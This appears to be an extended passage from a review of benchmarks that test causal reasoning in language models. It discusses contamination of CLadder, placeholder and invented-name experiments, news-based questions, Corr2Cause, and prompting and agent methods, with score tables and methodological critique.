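CLadder may now have the same problem, known as contamination. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's published generator to produce 9,866 new questions and gave them to OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6. The table shows the models' results overall and for two of the ten question types, along with those of a random forest, a standard program that combines the votes of many decision trees.

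| Model | Reasoning before the answer | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 55.5% | 55.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No | 71.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 76.3% | 50.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 91.7% | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 81.4% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
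| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |
| Random forest | – | 86.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so the models have gone from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. Open models score lower. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 71–82% for five models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The largest Olmo model scored 78% in their tests and 64% in Clarke and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Dai, Liu and colleagues let it write out its reasoning at greater length.

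GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 95.2% on CLadder's original anti-commonsense questions and 94.1% on the nonsense ones. Everyday beliefs therefore cannot explain these scores, but Clarke and colleagues think familiarity with CLadder can explain them. The questions have been public since 2023, and people have copied them into many other collections. New questions from the same generator do not solve the problem, because a model can learn the generator's patterns without memorising any single question.

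The random forest relied on those habits and had no built-in knowledge of causes. It used features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether words like "increase" appeared. After training on CLadder questions, it scored 87%, higher than any of the OpenAI models scored without reasoning.

Many questions about interventions, for example, first give the chance of the outcome without the cause and then the chance with it. A program that compares these two numbers and checks whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" is almost always right. It would fail on the umbrella question, because walkers with umbrellas fall more often although umbrellas have no effect. The program's success implies that CLadder rarely includes questions with such a misleading confounder. When there is no confounder, comparing the two numbers is also the correct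 method, and Dai and colleagues call such questions "causally naive". They sampled questions from random causal models for their own dataset, and 58% of those about interventions and counterfactuals were naive before filtering.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a causal calculation needs. Removing the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still got 61–71% right, where Clarke and colleagues would expect a reasoner to drop to 50%. That expectation seems too strict, because the test has no option for "cannot tell", and someone asked whether smoking makes cancer more likely would say yes even without the numbers. The experiment shows that models can get many labels right without the calculation, but not that they skip the calculation when they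 have the numbers.

The effect of single words is harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never when "hard-working" was changed to "working". It answered a nearly identical question about other variables correctly only 8% of the time.

Two columns of the table suggest that familiarity doesn't explain everything. A collider-bias question reports a correlation among selected cases and asks whether one cause affects the other. In the street example, it might say that fallen walkers are less likely to have met a peel if the road was wet, and ask whether wet roads affect peels. The answer is always no, or yes if the question is whether wet roads do *not* affect peels. This is the easiest pattern in CLadder, and the random forest learned it perfectly. Yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 59% and 70% on these questions with reasoning, which would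 be odd if they had learned CLadder's patterns in training.

Deterministic counterfactuals are questions about what would have happened in a different case, given exact rules. The random forest did no better than chance on them, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 93% with reasoning and about 70% without. Exposure may have taught the models subtler patterns than the random forest could use. Four open models that started at 52–64% all passed 94% overall after Clarke and colleagues trained them on 16,000 CLadder questions. But recalling a stored pattern should not require a reasoning phase, so the gain from reasoning suggests that the models worked out at least some of these answers. An overall score below about 87%, however, is not evidence of causal reasoning.

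Clarke and colleagues also report that the OpenAI models scored 49–52% on CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, even when the models could reason. They conclude that success on CLadder does not carry over. However, Dai and colleagues measured 58–70% on CounterBench for much smaller Qwen and Olmo models, and they classify its questions as ambiguous. The prompt or the wording of the questions may therefore explain some of the OpenAI models' low scores.

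CLadder's answer key is also imperfect. In a sample of 50 questions, Dai and colleagues found 8 that lacked necessary information, were ambiguous or had a wrong answer. If that share is typical, a perfect reasoner who matched the key on half of the faulty questions would score 92%. Small differences between models that score above 92% probably mean little.

### Turning one dataset into sixteen tests

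A model that understands a causal link should be able to do more with it than pick one answer. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *CausalityCheck*, build on this idea. They took 1,200 questions from CausalProbe-2024, the news-based set by Chi and colleagues, and used GPT-5 to expand each one into four tasks:

- Answer the original multiple-choice question.
- Judge whether the passage contains enough information to answer it.
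- Judge whether a proposed causal chain is correct.
- Place a conclusion in one of four classes, from "correct and reliable" to "incorrect and unreliable".

Each task comes in four versions: the original text, a rewording, one with an irrelevant addition, and one with an invented name in place of a real one. In one passage, growing interest in artificial intelligence leads to more media coverage, then to criticism of hype, and then to greater responsibility for the media to report accurately. The false chain ends with journalists understanding the technology better. The invented-name version calls artificial intelligence "synthetica cognita". After sampling and manual checks, 8,920 items remained.

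Li and colleagues tested 18 models, giving each a few worked examples in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 71.4%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 70.9% and Grok 4 at 70.6%. The six models that the paper classes as reasoning models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 62–67%, so reasoning before answering gave no visible advantage here.

On the original multiple-choice task, the best models scored almost 100%. Li and colleagues suspect the models had seen the news stories in training. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 100% with invented names, so the passages may make the answers easy to find.

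The first main error they report is misidentifying the causal chain. GPT-5 was 86% accurate at judging whether a passage contained enough information, but only 49% accurate at judging whether a chain was correct. Most other models showed a similar gap, but Grok 4 did not, scoring 72% and 77%. Each original question produced one correct and one incorrect chain, so a model that accepted every chain would score about 50%. The accuracy figures don't show whether GPT-5 did this or both accepted incorrect chains and rejected correct ones.

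The second error is answering from remembered facts instead of the passage, which Li and colleagues call reliance on empirical inference. They measure it by how much a model improves when invented names replace real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 12.6 percentage points and GPT-5.1 gained 5.1. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with invented names on three of the four tasks. Its whole gain came from the task with four classes, where its score rose from about 35% to 60%. Human annotators also agreed least on that task.

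Claude's gain came largely from the chain task, where its score rose from 48% on the original text to 93% with invented names. Li and colleagues looked at the passage about artificial intelligence and suggest that Claude avoids negative conclusions about a real technology. That may be true of this passage, but it would explain the whole increase only if the same avoidance affected a large share of the news stories.

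### What a label leaves out

Label tests remain popular partly because a program can mark them. Nobody has to judge whether each answer is plausible, which Zečević and colleagues did for their physics questions. A program can also mark thousands of answers, which makes the scores precise. GPT-5.5's 94.7% on CLadder has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, while a single answer among the 36 physics questions changes the score by almost 3 points. Labels also make very different systems easy to compare. Clarke and colleagues could compare a random forest with GPT-5.6 because both produce a yes or a no. For COPA, Gordon provides a program that repeatedly shuffles two systems' answers to estimate whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

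But a label discards information even when the questions are new and the answer key is correct. Some questions have no definite answer. One graph in the causal parrots experiments describes a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and two neighbours, John and Mary, who may phone when it rings. Asked whether an earthquake causes John to call, GPT-4 replied that it knew nothing about John. This answer was sensible but neither yes nor no, and the researchers left out GPT-4's results for this graph. They noted that if they filled such gaps with the correct answer, a model could raise its score by claiming not to know. The CausalityCheck task about missing information partly addresses this problem by giving credit for recognising that a question has no definite answer.

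A label can also be correct only because of a confounder that is missing from the question. Suppose the premise of a COPA-style question is that a man carried an umbrella, and the two possible effects are that he slipped or that he won a prize. A model would probably choose the slip, since umbrellas and slippery roads both go with rain, and that would probably be the answer marked correct. The model could score the point without recognizing that the umbrella did not cause the slip.

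Finally, a label does not distinguish a near tie from a certainty. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) quotes a COPA question in which bananas ripen and the possible effects are "We squeezed them" and "We ate them". Eating is the correct answer, but people also squeeze fruit to check whether it is ripe. The question about the tipped bottle is worth the same one point, though its answer is not in doubt. A model also earns the same point whether it assigns the correct answer a probability of 51% or 99%. Some systems calculate a strength for each option before choosing. ROCK, for example, estimates how much one event raises the chance of another. But the test records only which option the system chose. CLadder's questions about interventions have the same limitation. If a banana peel raised the chance of a fall from 1% to 1.1%, the answer to "Would a peel make a fall more likely?"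 would be yes, just as it is when the chance rises to 31%.

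## Experiments that remove familiar wording or familiar facts

Some researchers compare a model's scores with and without familiar names or facts to find out where its correct answers come from. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on what they removed, as long as they removed nothing that reasoning would also require.

### Placeholders instead of names

*Caliper* describes a program that replaces the variable names in causal questions with placeholders such as X1, while the causal graph, the probabilities and the correct answer are meant to stay the same. The experiment tested five small models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) and nine larger ones from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Hermes families (70 billion to about a trillion). It did not test closed models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions were 1,500 from CLadder (500 for each of Pearl's levels), all of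 CRASS and 1,000 from e-CARE. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Questions | Models | Guessing | Original names | Placeholders | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, observation | 5 small | 50% | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| CLadder, intervention | 5 small | 50% | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| CLadder, counterfactual | 5 small | 50% | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |
| CLadder, intervention | 9 larger | 50% | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |
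| CRASS | 4 small | 25% | 74.8% | 47.8% | 27.0 |
| CRASS | 9 larger | 25% | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 4 small | 50% | 68.3% | 57.2% | 11.1 |
| e-CARE | 9 larger | 50% | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.0 |

The CRASS and e-CARE averages leave out one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to every question.

On CLadder's intervention questions, 13 of the 14 models did worse with placeholders, and the larger models lost almost as much as the small ones. The small models' largest loss, 10.7 points, was on questions about average effects, which ask whether doing one thing makes another more likely. According to the paper, these questions most resemble claims that a model could have memorised, such as that smoking causes cancer. Results also varied by topic, from a loss of 21.3 points for vaccines to a gain of 8.8 points for water.

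CLadder's questions are supposed to supply everything needed for the calculation, so a drop in accuracy on them is informative, but some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper argues that placeholders do not simply make every question harder, because accuracy on observational questions did not fall. But the small models started at 50.8% on those questions, so close to guessing that their accuracy had little room to fall. On average-effect questions they started at 72.0% and lost about half of their lead over guessing. They lost a similar share of their lead on counterfactuals, so the larger drop on average-effect questions may only reflect a higher starting point. The 7.7-point drop on collider bias comes from 26 questions and amounts to two more wrong answers per model.

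The paper also ran the program on CLadder's nonsense questions, whose variables have made-up names. Replacing one meaningless word with another should not lower accuracy, and average accuracy on the intervention questions hardly changed. But accuracy was again too low to fall much. One model answered no to every question, another answered yes to 92% of them, and the other three scored near chance. The same models averaged about 62% with ordinary names, which suggests that the familiar names accounted for much of what they got right.

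This does not hold for every model. Clarke and colleagues point out that CLadder found essentially no change in performance on the nonsense questions. GPT-5.5 also did well on them when it could reason before answering.

### Damage done by the rewriting

*Caliper* prints three examples of questions that Qwen2.5-14B got right with the original names and wrong with placeholders. In one, the probability that an alarm rings is 42% for people who do not drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the new version gives figures for people who "drink coffee" and then asks about "X2 coffee". The model's answer changed from a certain yes to a no with a probability of 55%, and this uncertainty seems reasonable given the mismatched wording.

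In another example, some patients are assigned a drug treatment. Of those assigned it, 59% take the drugs and 29% have freckles, compared with 18% and 30% of the rest. The question is whether taking the drugs makes freckles more likely. Assignment raises drug-taking by 41 percentage points and lowers the share with freckles by one, so the answer is no, as long as assignment can affect freckles only through the drugs. The rewritten version calls freckles X3 when it gives the figures but, as printed, ends by asking about X2, which stands for "treatment".

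None of the three examples states the causal graph. If the models saw the questions in this form, the freckles question omits a condition needed to answer it. A model that answered it correctly with 99.5% confidence was probably relying on the everyday belief that drugs do not cause freckles. This supports the paper's claim that familiar names inflated the original scores but undermines the claim that the rewritten questions still contain everything needed to answer them.

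These examples are probably worse than average, because the paper chose the cases where the model's confidence fell most. It describes the faults as occasional, mild grammatical errors, and argues that grammar cannot explain why the drop is concentrated in certain levels and topics. Without a count of the damaged questions, it is hard to say how much of a 7-point drop they could explain.

Some models did better with the placeholders. After seeing five worked examples, all with ordinary names, Qwen2.5-14B answered 72.2% of the rewritten intervention questions correctly, compared with 64.0% of the originals without examples. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. Each loss was smaller than the average for the larger models, but about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. The paper's conclusion covers only models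 that answer without examples or further training.

### Commonsense questions without their nouns

The drops on CRASS and e-CARE are much larger, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning. These tests have no list of variables, so the program replaced every noun. The question about a vase that fell on a stone floor and broke would become a question about an X1 that fell on an X2 X3 and broke, and what would have happened if it had landed on an X4. The vase would survive if X4 were a mattress but not if it were an anvil, so even a perfect reasoner would have to guess.

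Other questions stay partly answerable because the program leaves verbs and adjectives unchanged. In the question about the spoon, "boiling" and "hot" would remain and point to the right answer. Such clues may explain how the larger models still scored 62% on CRASS, where guessing gives 25%.

The more nouns the program replaced, the more often models switched from a right answer to a wrong one. On e-CARE, models did this 21% of the time when up to two nouns were replaced and 37% of the time when eight or more were. The paper suggests that questions with more replacements lost more of the wording that models had memorised. But those questions also lost more of the facts needed to answer them, so a model that reasoned about causes would show the same pattern. The paper's summary figure, a drop in 39 of 40 comparisons, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because 26 of the 40 come from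 CRASS and e-CARE.

A fairer test would state the relevant facts along with the placeholders, for example that X1 is fragile and X4 is soft. The invented-name questions in CausalityCheck come closer to this because they leave the rest of the passage intact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on them than on the original questions.

### The same figures under different labels

Meaningful labels can help a language model answer a causal question even when the question includes all the necessary numbers. *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (Akiba, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model received identical numbers about small invented worlds, labeled either with meaningful names or with codes. The model reliably chose the correct causal structure when the names were meaningful, but with codes it often chose the wrong one or changed its answer, although its explanations still sounded coherent.

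The difference was clearest when an overall correlation was misleading. In the street example, the correlation between umbrellas and falls disappears if we compare only people on wet roads or only people on dry ones. A model that reasons from the figures would make this comparison whatever the variables were called, but a model can also pick the right structure without it by using the familiar fact that umbrellas don't trip people.

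This was a pilot demonstration with one model, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Using the labels can be reasonable, because figures alone often fit several causal structures and a scientist would use background knowledge to choose between them. It is worrying when the figures are enough to settle the question and the model still needs the labels.

### Questions about recent news

CausalProbe-2024 keeps ordinary wording but uses recent news to keep models from recalling the answers. Chi and colleagues collected BBC and *Guardian* articles from January to April 2024, after the August 2023 training cutoff of the newest model they tested. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the questions, each with a short background passage. The easy and hard versions have 3,461 questions each, and the hard version includes false cause-effect pairs, generated with GPT-3.5, to mislead the models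 being tested.

The table compares the results with three older tests. CausalNet is a set of 1,000 questions that ChatGPT wrote.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
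| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

All four models did worst on the news questions. Chi and colleagues argue that this is mainly because the articles were recent, since news articles contain few specialist terms and should not be hard to understand. The result is part of their case for level-1 reasoning.

The results in the table cast doubt on this. The easy and hard versions come from the same articles and are equally fresh, yet every model scored 5 to 7 points lower on the hard one. Three of the four models also scored higher on CausalNet than on e-CARE, even though CausalNet is newer. Difficulty affects the scores, and the comparison with older tests doesn't separate its effect from that of freshness.

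The number of answer options may also affect the scores. COPA and e-CARE offer two, so guessing gives 50%. A third version of CausalProbe has up to four correct answers per question, so it must offer at least four options. If the easy version also offers four, guessing gives only 25% there. We can adjust for this by assuming that a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. Claude 3 Opus would then know 72% of the answers on e-CARE and 68% on the easy version. GPT-3.5 would know 63% and 64%, and both Llama models would do better on the easy version than on e-CARE. Most of the apparent drop from e-CARE to the easy version would disappear.

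People also found the hard version somewhat difficult. Seventeen volunteers, all with at least a master's degree, each answered 20 of its questions and averaged 87%. Chi and colleagues then gave 260 questions to 13 of the volunteers, three people per question. For 28 questions, at most one of the three chose the official answer. On the remaining 232, Claude's score rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. The models still scored well below the volunteers, so faulty questions explain only part of their errors. But this gap is not evidence that the models failed because the news was new.

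Chi and colleagues also tried to measure freshness directly. Their method assumes that unfamiliar text contains some words to which a model assigns very low probability. For the 20% of words that Llama 3 found least probable, its average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each word) was 12.2 on COPA and 13.0 on e-CARE, but only 7.3 and 7.8 on the two news versions. They interpreted the lower values as a sign of freshness, but under the method's assumption, lower surprisal should mean that the text is more familiar. The values are most likely lower because GPT-3.5 writes predictable prose, in which case they reflect style. The publication dates are better evidence that the articles were not in the models' training data, although that data may have included text about similar events.

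Other findings also point to the difficulty of the task. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found that models' uncertainty on causal tasks varied with the complexity of the task, not the familiarity of the data. In the version of CausalProbe with several correct answers, GPT-3.5 scored about 75% and Claude about 85% under a rule that failed them on a question for choosing a wrong option but took off no credit for missing a correct one. Both models missed causes more often than they accepted false ones, even when the questions were about events they could not have memorised.

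### New questions from a public generator

Questions based on news articles are no longer new to a model once developers have trained it on those articles. Procedural generation, the method behind CLadder, is meant to solve this problem by having a program write new questions whenever researchers need them. But as Clarke and colleagues showed with their random forest, a model can instead learn patterns in the questions the program generates.

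Some of those habits come from the stories. In CLadder's easy set, each story has fixed directions of cause and effect, so a model that recognises the story can often predict the answer without using the numbers. The hard set reverses those directions. Other habits, such as the fixed answers to some questions about colliders, come from the graphs.

GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy set and 94.5% on the hard one, so it cannot have relied on the easy set's directions alone. Both sets are public, so it might have learned both patterns, though it would then need some way to tell which set a question came from. Contamination remains a reasonable suspicion. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced output in CLadder's style unprompted.

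In a transfer experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on 4,000 CLadder questions and tested them on CounterBench, where OpenAI's models had scored no better than chance when asked for a one-word answer. The open models scored about 50% before training and 59–72% afterwards. The random forest scored 79%. If OpenAI's models had learned CLadder's surface patterns in the same way as the open models, they should have scored above chance on CounterBench too. The researchers acknowledge that the commercial models do not seem to use the same transferable features. Either the commercial models use other patterns that work only on CLadder, or they reason about CLadder questions and fail on CounterBench for another reason.

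Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping generators private, building them from real systems, or at least comparing language models with a simple program trained on the public data. That comparison is also useful for placeholder tests, because their random forest doesn't use the variables' meanings and renaming the variables would barely affect it. A language model that keeps its score when the names are removed has therefore passed one test of reasoning, but it could still be using a shortcut that doesn't depend on names.

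### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions that use the same three events but have opposite answers. For example, one question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. The other asks whether the monsoon season causes an increase in both, and the answer is yes. One question of each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that has learned to link the events with the training answer should get the test question wrong.

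If every set of events worked like this, a model could answer from the form of the question alone. Half of the pairs therefore have a different causal structure. One example involves typing practice, typing speed and a city's budget week. Practice does increase typing speed during budget week, and budget week causes neither. Confounders, chains and colliders each have a separate set of 1,000 test questions.

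Wang and colleagues used one small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Without extra training, it scored 53% on confounders, 61% on chains and 63% on colliders. Training on questions and answers alone barely changed these scores (52%, 64% and 66%). When the training examples also contained reasoning steps, the scores rose to 89%, 69% and 86%. A variant that gradually stopped training the model to reproduce those steps reached 90%, 76% and 85%.

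Answer-only training seems to have taught the model little, either good or bad. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results to semantic matching, but a model that simply copied the answer from the matching training question would get almost every test question wrong, and this one scored slightly above chance.

A model could also achieve the high scores with less causal knowledge. Budget week has no obvious connection with typing, whereas umbrellas, traffic jams and the monsoon are all associated with each other. A model could check whether one of the three events is unrelated to the others, combine this with the form of the question, and get both examples right. The reasoning steps may have made this easier to learn, because they used stock sentences to state whether a causal path exists and gave the answer immediately after.

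Wang and colleagues also inserted irrelevant text before the reasoning steps. A robust reasoner should have ignored it, but accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model that had learned to write out all the steps and by 9 points for the variant.

### Stories that go against expectation

A model answering a short question has little to rely on except its general knowledge. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, instead used stories that state what caused what. They started from a chain of events, had a language model write a story about it, and then asked the models being tested whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly. They produced about 2,500 stories and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, concentrating on GPT-4o. To check that the stories were clear, they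 asked three graduate students to reconstruct the chains from 150 of them, and the students succeeded more than 98% of the time.

GPT-4o did very well on stories that told events in causal order and much worse on stories that told them in reverse. In one reversed story, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser, but the text began with the fundraiser and worked backwards. The model tended to treat whatever came first in the text as the cause. Neither worked examples nor a request to reason step by step helped much. Chi and colleagues had predicted that next-word training could lead to this error, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

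The second problem arose when a story conflicted with everyday knowledge. In one story, a woman's stressful job led to a lack of sleep, the lack of sleep made her unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness improved her thinking. A model asked whether the stressful job led to happiness should answer yes, because that follows from the story. GPT-4o often answered from general knowledge instead.

Yamin and colleagues repeated this with causal links from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other websites. For some stories a language model wrote new sentences about the links, and for others the researchers used the original sentences. They had the model label atypical links, then compared 100 stories containing such links with 100 that had none. They also tried a third way of getting answers, in which the model listed all the causal links in the story and the researchers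 took the answer from the resulting graph.

| Stories and links | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Answer from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, expected links | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| New sentences, atypical links | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Original sentences, expected links | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Original sentences, atypical links | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The drop for atypical links is large, but the answer key may be too strict. It counts an event as a cause whenever a chain of links connects it to the effect, and people do not always agree. A wet road makes people walk carefully, and walking carefully keeps them upright, but few would say that wet roads keep people upright. One atypical link in the study runs from streambank erosion to higher prices, and a model may reject it because the connection is too remote. The answer key also favours reading the answer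 from a graph, which always gives yes in such cases. The effect of sentence order is clearer evidence of a shortcut, because the order does not change what caused what.

Longer stories made both problems worse, but more complicated causal structures had much less effect. Accuracy was only slightly lower on stories with forks (one cause with several effects) and colliders (several causes with one effect) than on stories with simple chains.

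The graph results show that the models could extract the right information from the stories. In the reversed synthetic stories, answers from the graph were about 50% more accurate than the other answers, and as accurate as in stories told in causal order. GPT-4o's direct answers often contradicted its own graph. Yamin and colleagues then gave the model both the story and the graph it had extracted, and asked the questions again. On the reversed stories the improvement disappeared, even though the prompt contained the links that would have given the right answers.

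## What step-by-step reasoning and extra training change

Besides testing models with placeholders and unexpected facts, researchers have kept the question fixed and changed how the model works on it, by splitting the task into parts, training the model further or letting it write out steps. If models only recalled causal associations, writing out steps should help little on questions with no familiar content, because there would be nothing more to recall. A gain on such questions suggests that the model is working something out, although it may also have learned patterns specific to a particular test.

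### Inferring causes from correlations

Corr2Cause, a test by the makers of CLadder, uses only letters as variable names. Each item describes a closed system, so there are no hidden common causes. The item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and ends with a causal claim. The correct answer is yes only if the claim holds in every causal diagram that fits the list.

A three-variable item could come from the street example, with A for the peel, B for the wet road and C for the fall:

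- A correlates with C, and B correlates with C.
- A is independent of B.
- Claim: A directly causes C.

Solving it means connecting every pair of variables, then removing the link between A and B because they are independent. That leaves A–C–B. If C were a common cause of A and B, or a step in a chain between them, A and B would correlate. They don't, so both arrows must point into C, which makes C a collider, and the answer is yes.

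Now suppose A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is known. The links are still A–C–B, but C can't be a collider. Three diagrams fit: A causes C, which causes B; B causes C, which causes A; or C causes both. A directly causes C in only one of them, so the answer is no.

About 85% of the claims are false, so a model could get about 85% right by always saying no. Researchers therefore use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of a model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true claims it finds). Early models did badly on this measure. GPT-4 scored 29, while always saying yes would score about 26.

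Models trained on Corr2Cause itself scored high on it, but much lower when the wording or variable names changed. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) recounts that RoBERTa, a small model, scored 95 after this training but 55 when the questions were reworded. A trained GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when the variables were renamed. The original names were letters with no everyday meaning, so the model can't have lost any familiar facts. It must have tied its answers to the letters themselves.

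The program that generated the puzzles' diagrams drew arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters followed the same order, a model could learn that A may cause B but B never causes A. Dai and colleagues shuffle the labels in their own training data to prevent this shortcut.

### Reasoning models and smaller steps

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, without training them on Corr2Cause. One prompt named the Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard method that works like the example above, and listed its main steps. A second set-up used four prompts, which asked the model in turn to find the links, find the colliders, work out any other arrows that must follow, and judge the claim. A small program passed each answer to the next prompt.

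| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, earlier result | 20.9% | 47.7% | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 53.3% | 81.8% | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 70.2% | 62.8% | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 73.4% | 87.7% | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 90.9% | 77.8% | 83.8 |

The newer models also received instructions, so their improvement over GPT-4 isn't entirely due to the models themselves. But instructions alone don't seem to explain it either, because an earlier project split the algorithm into eight steps for other models, and most of those models still scored below 50.

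These scores are hard to explain by recalled causal associations, since nobody has written down whether A causes C in a particular puzzle. The models had a recalled or supplied method, but applying a known method to new facts still counts as causal reasoning in the sense used here, just as a student who uses long division is calculating. The experiment doesn't show that the models would have chosen the right method unprompted. The scores also come from the standard test set, so they don't show how well the models would perform after the renaming that made the trained GPT-3 fail.

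With four prompts, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both found the links perfectly and the colliders almost perfectly (F1 of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1). Most of the errors came in the later steps, where o3-mini's score fell to 0.95 on the remaining arrows and 0.84 on the final claim, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 0.90 and 0.80. Using four prompts improved accuracy but increased the tokens used per question from 4,000 to about 11,000 for o3-mini and from 8,000 to more than 25,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

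The researchers also compared the written reasoning of a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model with the answers of Llama 3.3, the ordinary model it was built from. They chose about 100 puzzles on which Llama made a mistake in finding the links and the reasoning model made none. The reasoning model went back over individual links, often after writing "Wait" or "Hold on", and took 66 small steps on average.

Llama made more mistakes when the puzzle gave fewer statements that a pair of variables was independent. One statement is enough to remove the link between them, but Llama often seemed to remove it only when there were several. It appears to have responded to repetition rather than applied the rule. The sample contains only puzzles that the reasoning model got right, so it can't show whether the reasoning model's rechecking produced its correct answers or also occurs when it fails.

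### Causal prompts and outside tools

Structured prompts have had mixed results on CLadder. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, tested 13 models on 1,000 CLadder questions and two altered versions of each. One version replaced the effect with something unrelated, so that, for example, smoking affected ice cream sales. The other replaced both cause and effect with made-up words.

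Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65% on the ordinary questions to 54% with made-up words. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89% to 87%, and o3-mini went from 86% to 87%. The larger models' totals are close to the random forest's, so they are weak evidence of reasoning, but they show that these models didn't depend much on familiar names.

The researchers then tried several methods with GPT-4o:

| Method | All questions | Counterfactuals |
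|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 82.0% | 67.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 83.2% | 68.4% |
| Six fixed causal steps | 79.6% | 63.0% |
| Six steps, choosing among alternatives | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Write and run a causal program | 90.8% | 90.0% |

The six fixed steps raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62% to 70% in CLadder's original experiments, but they later lowered GPT-4o's slightly. Newer models may already use a suitable procedure, in which case a fixed list of steps can interfere with it.

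The largest gain came from having GPT-4o translate each question into a program that did the calculation with DoWhy, a software library for causal inference. This suggests that many of its counterfactual errors were in choosing or carrying out the calculation. An analysis of 100 wrong answers partly supports this. GPT-4o used the wrong formula in 27 and answered by intuition in 23, but in 42 it misunderstood the question, which DoWhy can't fix by itself. The prompt for writing programs also included three worked examples, one for each of Pearl's levels, which may have helped GPT-4o interpret the questions.

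### An agent that asks about interventions

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) describes a system that leaves even less of the decision to the language model. The system asks the model to propose eight causal diagrams for a Corr2Cause puzzle. A separate program finds a question for which the diagrams imply different answers, such as whether C would change if someone set A. The model answers the question three times, and the program takes the majority answer and raises the probability of the diagrams consistent with it. After up to 20 rounds, the program uses the most probable diagram to judge the puzzle's claim.

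The same models scored 27–34 on Corr2Cause when asked directly and 73–93 with this system. GLM-5.1, the best of them, rose from 34 to 93 without extra training.

But nobody carries out an intervention, and the model answers every question from the same list of correlations, so its answers can't add facts that the list leaves out. In the second version of the worked example, three diagrams fit, and we can't tell from the list whether setting A would change C. A system that settled on the diagram in which A causes C would wrongly accept the claim. The loop may help by making the model consider several diagrams and check their consequences, but this is different from learning through experiments.

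The low starting scores are also hard to interpret. Even with its reasoning mode on, GLM-5.1 scored 34, about half of what o3-mini scored in the 2025 study. The difference may partly reflect the methods, since Roy and Parbhoo average F1 over six types of causal claim and their direct prompt may have given less guidance. Llama 7B, the weakest model, got 17% of the direct questions right, roughly what it would get by always saying yes. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a tendency to accept claims.

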